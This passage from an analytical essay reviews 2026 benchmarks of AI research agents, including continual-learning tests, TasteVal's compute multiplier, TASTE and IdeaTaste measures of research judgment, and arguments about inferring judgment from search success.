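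Reused code also keeps the assumptions made for the earlier task. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch contacts ten at a time and stop at 130, then reused it on later tasks where there might be more than 130. Among 1,574 runs, those whose scripts had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

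### Anchoring on old lessons

Anchoring means staying too close to an earlier answer. On another transformer task, Sonnet received 21 matched cards, one of which described one type of correction model as the best known result. Sonnet built a model of that type and reached a valid solution in 9.2 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With shuffled cards, it took 21.4 minutes but explored more widely and reached a lower error of 0.543. With no cards, it reached 0.538.

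A correct lesson can also hurt later results. In the first of a series of Kaggle competitions, Opus 5 started a large experiment before saving any solution, ran out of time and submitted nothing. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. In a later competition, this stateful copy followed the rule, trained a small model on part of the data, made only two valid submissions and scored 0.978. The reset copy made eight, combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998. Other work on the same machine also slowed this series, so the rule may not be the only cause of the gap.

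One remedy is to limit where a lesson applies. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this on a series of code-repair tasks from several recurring families. With the stored skills and everything else held fixed, which tasks could retrieve a skill determined whether it improved or harmed overall performance.

In some Continual AutoResearch failures, the agent benefits from an earlier lesson but then chooses a poor final solution. GPT-5.6-Sol reused its earlier forecasting method and within five minutes had a solution with a hidden error of 0.545. It kept tuning to the development data and finally selected a model with a hidden error of 1.049, while the reset copy finished at 0.523. The efficiency gain on this task was +55.0 points, but the final gain was −16.9. This is a weakness of the efficiency measure, which still counts a good solution after the agent has discarded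 it.

### Task order and repetition

Each series in Continual AutoResearch has a fixed order, so an order that puts the most useful task first would inflate every agent's gains. A longer series may also change the result. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same weather forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first-solution gain was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points, but its efficiency gain fell from −1.8 to −3.6 and then −31.4. They ran each length only once. Froger and colleagues have better evidence that a long history can be harmful. When they let agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history instead of summarising it at 200,000, all three models they tested solved fewer software tasks.

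A series of tasks can't show transfer unless the agent is compared with a copy whose memory is reset, because later tasks may be easier or harder than earlier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and agents keep their memory throughout. It mainly compares results from one submission per level with results after feedback and a second submission. The second submission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, which measures how well agents use feedback. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels, but the paper gives no score for the same system without its memory.

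Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison three times, but only for GPT-5.6-Sol. The first-solution and final gains varied by at most 0.75 points, but the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.14. That variation is larger than the entire gain of GPT-5.6-Sol or GPT-5.4, though Qin and colleagues call it small relative to the overall effects, and it is small next to Kimi's 21.3 points. If 7.14 is the range of the three results, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and a gain of 3 points would need about eight pairs of runs to be two standard errors from zero. Sonnet's final scores may vary more than GPT-5.6-Sol's, given how often its reset copy failed.

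Froger and colleagues ran each series three or five times. GPT-5.4 solved almost the same average share of software tasks with and without resets, but the share it solved in all three runs was 7.6 percentage points lower without resets. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also averages five runs per system and varies the order of the problems.

### Other ways to build the test

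The tests differ most in how much their designers control what the problems share. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks designed so that later ones can reuse chosen parts of earlier work. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using one hidden rule for a whole series of simple games.

| Test | What the problems share | Main comparison | Main finding |
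|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Data, type of equation or suitable methods | Stateful and reset copies | Faster start, little change in final results |
| Shu and colleagues | Partial solutions, evidence or workflows | Memory designs on planned and unplanned series | Unplanned series often show little gain, and memory can do harm |
| Asawa and colleagues | Hidden facts about one environment | Stateful and reset copies | The best system achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement |
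| Mittal and colleagues | A hidden rule set by the tester | Agents that swap places partway through | Models often missed the rule or failed to use it |

According to Shu and colleagues, a series of tasks with no planned overlap can hardly distinguish one memory design from another, while planned series separate them more clearly. Asawa and colleagues argue that joining tasks from existing benchmarks does not test learning, because a capable model can solve them without experience. Froger and colleagues joined such tasks to see what happens in ordinary use. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their reset scores, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three models wrote much less text per task, so experience again saved effort without improving the results. An unplanned series is a better guide to what a user would gain than a planned one, which shows what an agent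 can learn when there is something to learn.

In one task from Continual Learning Bench, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, many of the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

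The gain is a share of the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (stateful − reset) / (maximum − reset).

If the reset copy uses 12 of 15 queries, its reward is 0.2. If the stateful copy uses 6, its reward is 0.6. The maximum reward is 1, so the stateful copy gains 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%. Dividing by the possible gain makes strong and weak agents easier to compare than a plain difference does.

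Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, when it kept its whole conversation history. Its gain was 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. For GPT-5.4, the dedicated memory system Mem0 matched the plain history at about 20%, while another, ACE, reached 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, also found that models with direct access to the full context remain competitive with dedicated memory systems.

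Asawa and colleagues then looked at the first question after each change to the environment, when an agent has to rely on older knowledge. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on these questions, so their improvement came from repeated exposure to one version of the environment. Even a high gain on this benchmark mostly reflects learning local facts, such as where the prices are, because the designers chose knowledge that is useful nowhere else.

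With LatentGym, researchers can tell why an agent failed to learn. In one game, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told whether each guess is too high or too low. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But across a series of ten games, the number always comes from a small hidden set, such as 137 and 793. An agent that notices this needs at most two guesses.

When the answers came from a set of three numbers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly went back to halving the range in later games. When the answers fell within a narrow band, Gemini listed the range of all nine previous answers but still started from the middle of the full range. Explaining the hidden rule to the models sometimes made them do worse, because they applied it too rigidly. Two of these models are old, and newer ones may well notice such patterns.

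Mittal and colleagues switch agents partway through to measure how well agents gather evidence separately from how well they use it. Agent A plays the first K games, then agent B takes over with A's full history. Replacing A while keeping B shows which agent gathers more useful evidence, and replacing B while keeping A shows which uses it better.

Mittal and colleagues tried this on two versions of a small model, one trained on single games and one on whole series. Over ten number games, the original model scored 2.23 in total, the version trained on single games 3.36 and the version trained on series 5.78. Having the series-trained version gather the evidence raised the score on the remaining games by 1% to 17%, and having it use the evidence raised the score by 13% to 30%. Most of its advantage therefore came from acting on what the history already contained. On games the model had not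 seen, series training beat the original model by 14% on average. They didn't compare it with single-game training there, so part of the gain may have come from getting better at games in general.

The same exchange would work for research tasks. A stateful agent could run the experiments on the circles, and two different agents could then take its complete record and work on the schedule. Since both would have the same record, if one did much better, the difference would come from how it used the record.

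## Measuring research judgment separately from search

A better score on a second problem doesn't show whether an agent chose better experiments or only wrote better code. Several tests from 2026 therefore evaluate the choice of experiments directly, ideally before anyone knows the results. These tests need a standard for good choices, and each standard in use has problems.

### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

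In TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, two agents divide the work. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but never writes or runs their code. A second agent, the Coder, implements each experiment on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) and writes a report, which the Researcher reads before designing the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

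The benchmark has eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn created the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its scores on a validation set, while a hidden test set determines the result.

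Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions and with the same Coder, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, while a model's result is its average over six runs per task, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages the models.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal measures experimental judgment by the computing time it saves. Suppose the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 GPU hours, and a model first reaches that score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. In general it is

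M = h_expert(s) / h_model(s),

where s is the final score of whichever run ended lower, and h is the number of GPU hours needed to reach it. The lower run counts as having used its whole budget. If a weak model finishes at a score that the expert passed after 4 hours, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

Once a model has passed the expert's final score, this ratio does not measure any further progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units. The figure for Opus 5.5 is the ratio of Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.0 multiplied by the ratio of Opus 5.0 to the experts.

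Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 has a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the best expert. GPT-4 has a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since.

A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only final scores, regardless of how quickly a run reached them. On its scale, a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

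These trends come from the same runs but can suggest very different rates of progress. Suppose the expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1, while one that is 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.2. The second model has twice the compute multiplier of the first (4 against 2), but its final score is only 9% higher. When progress slows late in a run, a small lead in score can greatly reduce the computing time needed to match the expert's final score. With only eight tasks, the test for a break in the final-score trend (p = 0.12) may also have missed some acceleration.

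Splitting the work between two agents could disadvantage a model that thinks better while it codes. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the split, not a measurable difference. The single agent launched about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score.

### What the Researchers did with 40 hours

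Newer models make better use of the end of a run. In the last 10 of the 40 GPU hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved the test score of their selected solution, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. If every experiment took equally long and none built on another, the best would fall in the last quarter of the budget 25% of the time. GPT-5's rate is about what we would expect without any learning during the run, while Fable 5.1's is well above it. Older models such as o1 typically spent their time adjusting the settings of their first valid solution.

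The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human runs began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway unless the code had a bug.

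More thinking seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 that had to produce at least 200,000 tokens of text before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain. In these runs, the model commonly wrote down numerical predictions in advance and conditions for stopping an experiment early.

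To see how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts.
- **Modified:** at least one published part with a structural change.
- **Invented:** at least one structural part that doesn't exist in the literature.

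None of the 540 submissions was classified as Invented, and none of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs was either, including failed and rejected ones. Most submissions from runs with multipliers below 0.5 were Tuned. In every group with higher multipliers, most were Composed.

The human experts invented nothing either: 20% of their submissions were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty GPU hours on a task with a clear score may not reward invention, so the lack of it isn't clear evidence of a limit on the models. The result does show that a Researcher can beat a good expert on these tasks without a new idea.

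### When nobody supplies the metric

All the systems in the earlier sections work toward a score they were given. Jaffe and Sherburn tested what happens when the score is withheld, using altered versions of four tasks. The Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how the evaluator calculated it, and it had no validation set. The table gives the compute multipliers on the same four tasks.

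| Model | Metric supplied | Metric withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by half or more, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline had the metric, so the models might compare better with people who also lacked it.

Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

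### Judgment from training and learning during the run

Each TasteVal run starts afresh on a problem that Jaffe and Sherburn chose. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 therefore reflects both the judgment that the model brought from its training and whatever it learned from its experiments during the 40 hours. A model with excellent initial judgment that learned nothing from its results could get the same multiplier as one that started with poor judgment but learned quickly.

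The midpoint wipe that Li and colleagues used on agents could separate the value of the Researcher's experience from the value of its best solution. After 20 GPU hours, the tester would replace the Researcher with a fresh copy that has the best solution so far but none of the reports. If the fresh copy made equally good progress over the remaining 20 hours, the first copy's experience added little beyond the solution itself.

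TasteVal also can't show transfer, because no Researcher carries anything from one task to the next. Testing for transfer would require both copies that keep their state between tasks and copies that are reset, as in Continual AutoResearch. The rapid trend since December 2025 is across different models, each with new training, and no single system in it improved through experience with the tasks.

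The tasks are easier to judge than much of frontier research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and is not very noisy, and everything runs on one GPU. However, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run including salary, so a comparison at equal cost would presumably favour the model even more.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

To test foresight on its own, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs and asked models to predict each validation score. The models saw the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in that run. The error is

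|predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier consecutive scores.

Suppose a run has scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.72. The changes are 0.10 and 0.02, with an average of 0.06. If a model predicts 0.76 for the next experiment and the result is 0.73, the prediction is off by 0.03. Dividing that by the average change gives an error of 0.5.

Using the run's last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608, and using its best score gives 0.561. No predictor could get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and this floor, reaching an error of roughly 0.41. Errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the fitted curve, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. This progress is slow compared with a compute multiplier that doubles every three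 months, so perhaps better foresight accounts for only a small part of the multiplier's rise.

Human experts are a weak baseline for predicting research outcomes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs in language processing, the majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, was right only 60.0% of the time.

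Standard models of the time did no better than guessing on the full test set of 1,585 pairs of ideas. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and its accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%. At least one idea in every test pair was newer than the model's training data. On the 45 pairs given to the experts, the model got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, a difference of only seven pairs.

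The model learned from the outcomes of past experiments and then predicted the outcomes of different ones better, which is a fairly direct case of cross-problem memory for judgment, stored in weights. However, it learned from other people's published results, not from its own search. Its accuracy was lower, at 63.6%, on a small set of unpublished projects, which are closer to the options a researcher has to choose between.

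### Forecasts by agents that designed the experiments

Most search logs are not enough to judge whether an agent chose well, because they contain no results for the experiments it decided against. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by attempting every proposed experiment. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, set a passing threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the five. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

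Kanke gave the same paper and the same five written plans to a fresh copy of each model, which could not search the literature, look at the paper's code or see the first agent's reasoning. If designing an experiment helps an agent predict its result, the first agent's forecasts should be more accurate than the fresh copy's.

The comparison uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192 and the fresh copies 0.198. The interval for the difference runs from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 against them, so the agents had no measurable advantage. Both did better than a forecast based only on how often such events occur, which scored 0.240.

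Two features of the design make this problem less serious. The plans had to be complete enough for a stranger to carry out, so they contained much of what the agent knew. And in the teams, the copy that made the forecasts had no tools and had not done the searching; it had only read its teammates' drafts. The agents had not yet run any experiments, so the result is evidence about what reading and planning add to a forecast. A week of experiments might add more.

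The agents' rankings were also unimpressive. An agent's first choice matched the experiment that three model auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first did only 3 percentage points worse, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Agents tended to write obvious follow-ups first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had written them. For one paper, all eight single researchers and teams built on the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

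Pass rates are also a poor basis for judging these agents. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed their own thresholds in 25% of sound experiments, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 52%, but the two GPT models usually set a stricter test by requiring the lower or upper end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold. Reviewers also found the evidence informative in half of the experiments that failed their thresholds, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis.

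All the labels in rTaste come from language models, two of which were also being tested, and each condition ran once. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of their rankings, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

### Two results from Anthropic in August 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

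In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) published *TASTE*, which tests models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models choose one proposal from each pair, with no experiments or score to consult, and a choice is correct if it matches the preference of an experienced researcher. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

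The two results are compatible. An agent with a measurable target can try many methods and keep whichever works, so it can succeed with mediocre judgment about any single one. It can't do this when choosing between two written proposals. The first result therefore supports trusting agents on problems with a reliable measure, but is weaker evidence about whether they would pick the right safety problem to work on. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the people behind it also distinguishes between taste in easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify research, and is uncertain how far the first carries over to the second.

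Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. A guesser's score on that many pairs has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to think for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time.

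Sarah Wang's rerun on three newer models, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), didn't show progress. Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, this is weak evidence of a decline, but it makes it hard to argue that the rapid improvement on TasteVal extends to choosing proposals.

One weakness is that models give too much weight to the question that prompted a proposal. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers' instructions, which the models also received, were not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose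 by 17 percentage points.

### Whether expert preference is a fair standard

The TASTE labels come from ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience, who scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the pair reached 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which raises agreement to 77%.

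A commenter on LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which matches the paper's timetable of 150 minutes for every 15 proposals.

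Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In a further 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An experiment could settle the disagreements about facts, so a model that disagrees with the expert about them may turn out to be right.

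Wen and colleagues found that five experts voting together could not predict which of two methods would work, so this worry is more than theoretical. Expert preference seems a reasonable standard for deciding whether a model can stand in for a colleague's feedback, but it is a poor standard for whether the research would succeed. Much of safety research has no better standard, because it concerns future systems that nobody can test yet. However, many of the 92 pairs describe ordinary experiments, and running both proposals in even 20 of them would show how often the experts had picked the better one.

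### Choosing a direction

TasteVal supplies the problem, rTaste supplies a paper to start from, and TASTE supplies the proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent could search the literature of one of four fields up to the end of 2025, and wrote a proposal for new research. Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that human researchers published in those fields between January and August 2026.

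A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every human paper, the benchmark counts the headings on which at least one similar proposal agrees with it. Rare agreements count for more. If a fraction p of human papers agree with another human paper under some heading, that heading has the weight

w = −log₂ p.

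Suppose half of the papers share their type of contribution with a similar paper, but only one in 16 shares its research plan. Matching a type then has a weight of 1, and matching a plan has a weight of 4.

Human papers don't match one another closely on this measure. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields, the 2026 papers score 13.56% against each other. On average across the fields, the agents' proposals reached only 18% of the human level, and the literature they cited reached about 26%. Populations of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

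The agents predicted the problems and motivations of a field's future work much better than its approaches and plans, which they seldom got right. This fits the rTaste finding that agents propose sound but obvious next steps.

Agreement with a research community is a questionable measure of taste because the best proposal could be one that nobody else had thought of. Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked experts to review proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. However, this check relies on experts' expectations of success, which Wen and colleagues found unreliable.

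The ranking of models is also odd. Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, reached 5.95% on ideas in machine learning systems with its best set-up, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, reached 2.32%. The older model seems unlikely to have better research judgment. Perhaps its proposals are vaguer and so match more papers, or newer models have converged on a narrower set of ideas. The comparison also includes small, cheap models, and larger ones may do better.

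Citations are another possible standard. *TastyBench* tests whether models can tell which of two papers collected citations faster, and finds that frontier models are quite bad at it, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure too. Testing a choice of research direction against results would require pursuing the rejected direction as well as the chosen one. Kanke could do this for small experiments because a typical one took 12 minutes to implement, but a research direction can take a group several years.

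## Arguments for and against inferring judgment from search success

A rising score could mean that a system acquired judgment during the run, or that it had good judgment from the start and used it. An argument for one of these claims may not support the other.

### The argument from practice

Researchers learn to judge which experiments will reveal most about a new material by running experiments and finding out which ones were informative. A discovery system runs far more experiments than a person can, so it should acquire more judgment. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broad case of this kind in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience. They expect AI agents to learn mainly from their own actions and the results instead of from human data. But they point out that language models usually carry little or nothing from one conversation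 to the next, so their case is mostly about future agents.

The best reply is that research progress depends on how much a researcher learns from each result and how well they choose the next experiment, as well as on the number of experiments. More experiments improve those choices only if the results change whatever makes them. In the invented circle run, the results change the archive, which the scheduling run never reads.

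A system can also choose well without much practice, by learning more from each result or by thinking for a long time about each option. Good choices in a run are therefore weak evidence that the system learned to make them during that run.

Practice also seems to teach a lot that applies only to one field. Some habits carry over, such as changing one thing at a time, but an expert who moves to a new field usually has to relearn which results are surprising. Even a system that had learned from 100 packings might be poor at judging which scheduling experiments are worth running.

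### The argument from records

Even if a system learns nothing during a run, developers could train a later model on its records. These records can include failures, which published papers mostly leave out. Wen and colleagues showed that training on the outcomes of past experiments can improve predictions of new ones, so using search records to train research judgment is realistic.

However, someone has to do the training, and search records usually lack results for the experiments that the system rejected. The records can also go out of date. If a weak proposer crashed every time it tried to write an optimiser, its records would suggest that optimisers are a bad idea, which would be false for a stronger proposer. The argument is a good reason to keep search records, but not to credit the system that produced them with better judgment.

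### The argument from interpretation

Repeating a doubtful measurement and giving up a failed hypothesis are useful on almost any problem. If a model interprets its own results well on one problem, it can probably do so on the next, because it uses the same weights for both. This argument concerns judgment the model already has, so it doesn't require memory between problems.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test of this skill at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Their system, Albert, explores five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws that differ from those on Earth. After some initial observations, one agent proposes hypotheses and experiments, a second chooses which experiment to run, and a third carries it out. The second agent also decides when to stop and submit a theory. Albert receives measurements but no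 score, so it can't simply keep whatever scores best.

The best reply to the argument is that the results are uneven across worlds. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. Someone who had seen only the chemistry results would have expected GPT-5.5 to do much better in the other worlds than it did.

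These scores also have weaknesses as a measure of judgment. Each is the best of three runs, so it overstates typical performance. A model equally likely to find one, two or three laws in a run would average 2.0 per run, but 2.67 for its best of three. The scoring also ignores false laws, which a good researcher would care a great deal about. A model that invents two extra laws can therefore tie with one that claims only what it has evidence for.

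### The objection from selection

A score can rise because the system keeps its best attempt, as with the best of N independent draws. A result that selection alone could produce is not evidence of learning. Agents built on o1-preview and other models of its time behaved much like this on AI research tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that most of their solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted new solutions over ten times faster than human experts, and occasionally one was very good.

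The best reply is that selection is also a way of learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well, which can change how it approaches the next problem. Selection may improve the searcher, and not just a solution such as a packing, when it chooses among weights, search strategies or pieces of advice. The objection therefore applies more strongly to FunSearch, which selects only programs, than to ThetaEvolve, which also trained the model that proposes them.

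### Shallow and deep optimisation

Shallow optimisation finds improvements that a short attempt can reach from the search's current position. Deep optimisation needs a chain of steps, some of which bring no gain by themselves. In the circle problem, changing the number of random starts is shallow. Proving an upper limit on the score of any packing is deep, because the proof might need several lemmas, none of which would improve a packing. An archive that keeps only high-scoring programs would discard the early steps of such work.

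The distinction between search memory and research judgment matters when someone uses success over a short period to predict success over a longer one. In METR's tests, every AI agent beat the human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts beat the best agent scores, and they kept improving when they had longer. Someone who compared them only at two hours would have wrongly concluded that the agents would also do better on longer projects.

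The best reply is that the boundary between shallow and deep work moves as models improve, because a stronger model can do in one attempt what a weaker one could do only through a long chain of attempts, if at all. The METR results concern old models, and the newest models in TasteVal often improve their solutions late in a run. So a large shallow gain doesn't show whether a model can do deep work.

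### The objection from the supplied problem

People usually choose the problem and write the evaluator before a run starts. These are among the hardest decisions in research, and the system's score is not evidence of how well it would make them.

Setting up the search takes judgment too. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* that only 9% of the agents they surveyed used any automated optimisation. They attribute this to the choices an engineer must make to set up a learning loop.

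In a second ARIA test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, using noisy measurements and paying for each experiment after the first 15. Rowstron and Chadha had a conventional optimiser written for the same task as a baseline. A program with no research judgment can work on a problem that people have specified this fully, so a good score alone is not evidence of judgment.

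The best reply is that research students also tend to work on problems someone else chose, and their supervisors still learn a lot about their judgment from the experiments they run. This seems right to me for experimental judgment.

 The objection therefore limits the inference to experimental judgment but doesn't defeat it.

### The objection from a single problem

Random restarts might help on every problem, only on problems where a search can get stuck in many places, or only with circles. The record of the circle-packing run fits all three possibilities. More attempts at the packing can't show which is right, because all three predict the same results there, but trying random restarts on a different problem can.

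A lesson can still be specific to one problem after its details are removed. In some of the materials runs, Albert could pass advice to later runs, but a filter removed exact mixtures to leave only strategy. "Check a promising measurement before trusting it" would be good advice in any noisy laboratory. A rule to stop after about 20 experiments might work only because of what experiments cost in this test. GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments per run when it could write code, and about 22.5 when it also had memory. Either kind of advice could explain the drop, because every run worked on the same problem. Overall, Rowstron and Chadha found surprisingly little automatic benefit from adding memory or code.

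The best reply is that a model may already know from its training that noise is a problem everywhere and that experiment prices vary, so it can work out which lessons are likely to be general. But then the ability to sort lessons came from training, and the model's improvement during the run is not evidence of that ability.

### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

The mathematical results of 2026 are a much harder test for both sides. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models.

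The most informative release about general ability came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

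One model succeeding on hundreds of problems in many fields is strong evidence of general ability in its weights. Selection explains which 372 problems appear in the release, but not how a single agent could prove even one difficult theorem. Unlike a circle packing, a proof earns no score if it is only nearly correct, so the agent had to decide which approaches to pursue without an evaluator that rewarded partial progress.

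The results also count against the idea that AI systems can do only shallow optimisation. A search with an evaluator is well suited to finding counterexamples, but only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. djbinder found that about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer noticed what looks like good judgment in the choice of methods. He describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used it. The trick had appeared in papers by Sauer and others, so the model probably learned it in training. Choosing it for both problems is impressive, but doesn't show that solving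 one helped with the other.

General ability in mathematics may not extend to judgment in other fields, as the poor result of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on TASTE suggests.

### Who chose the problems

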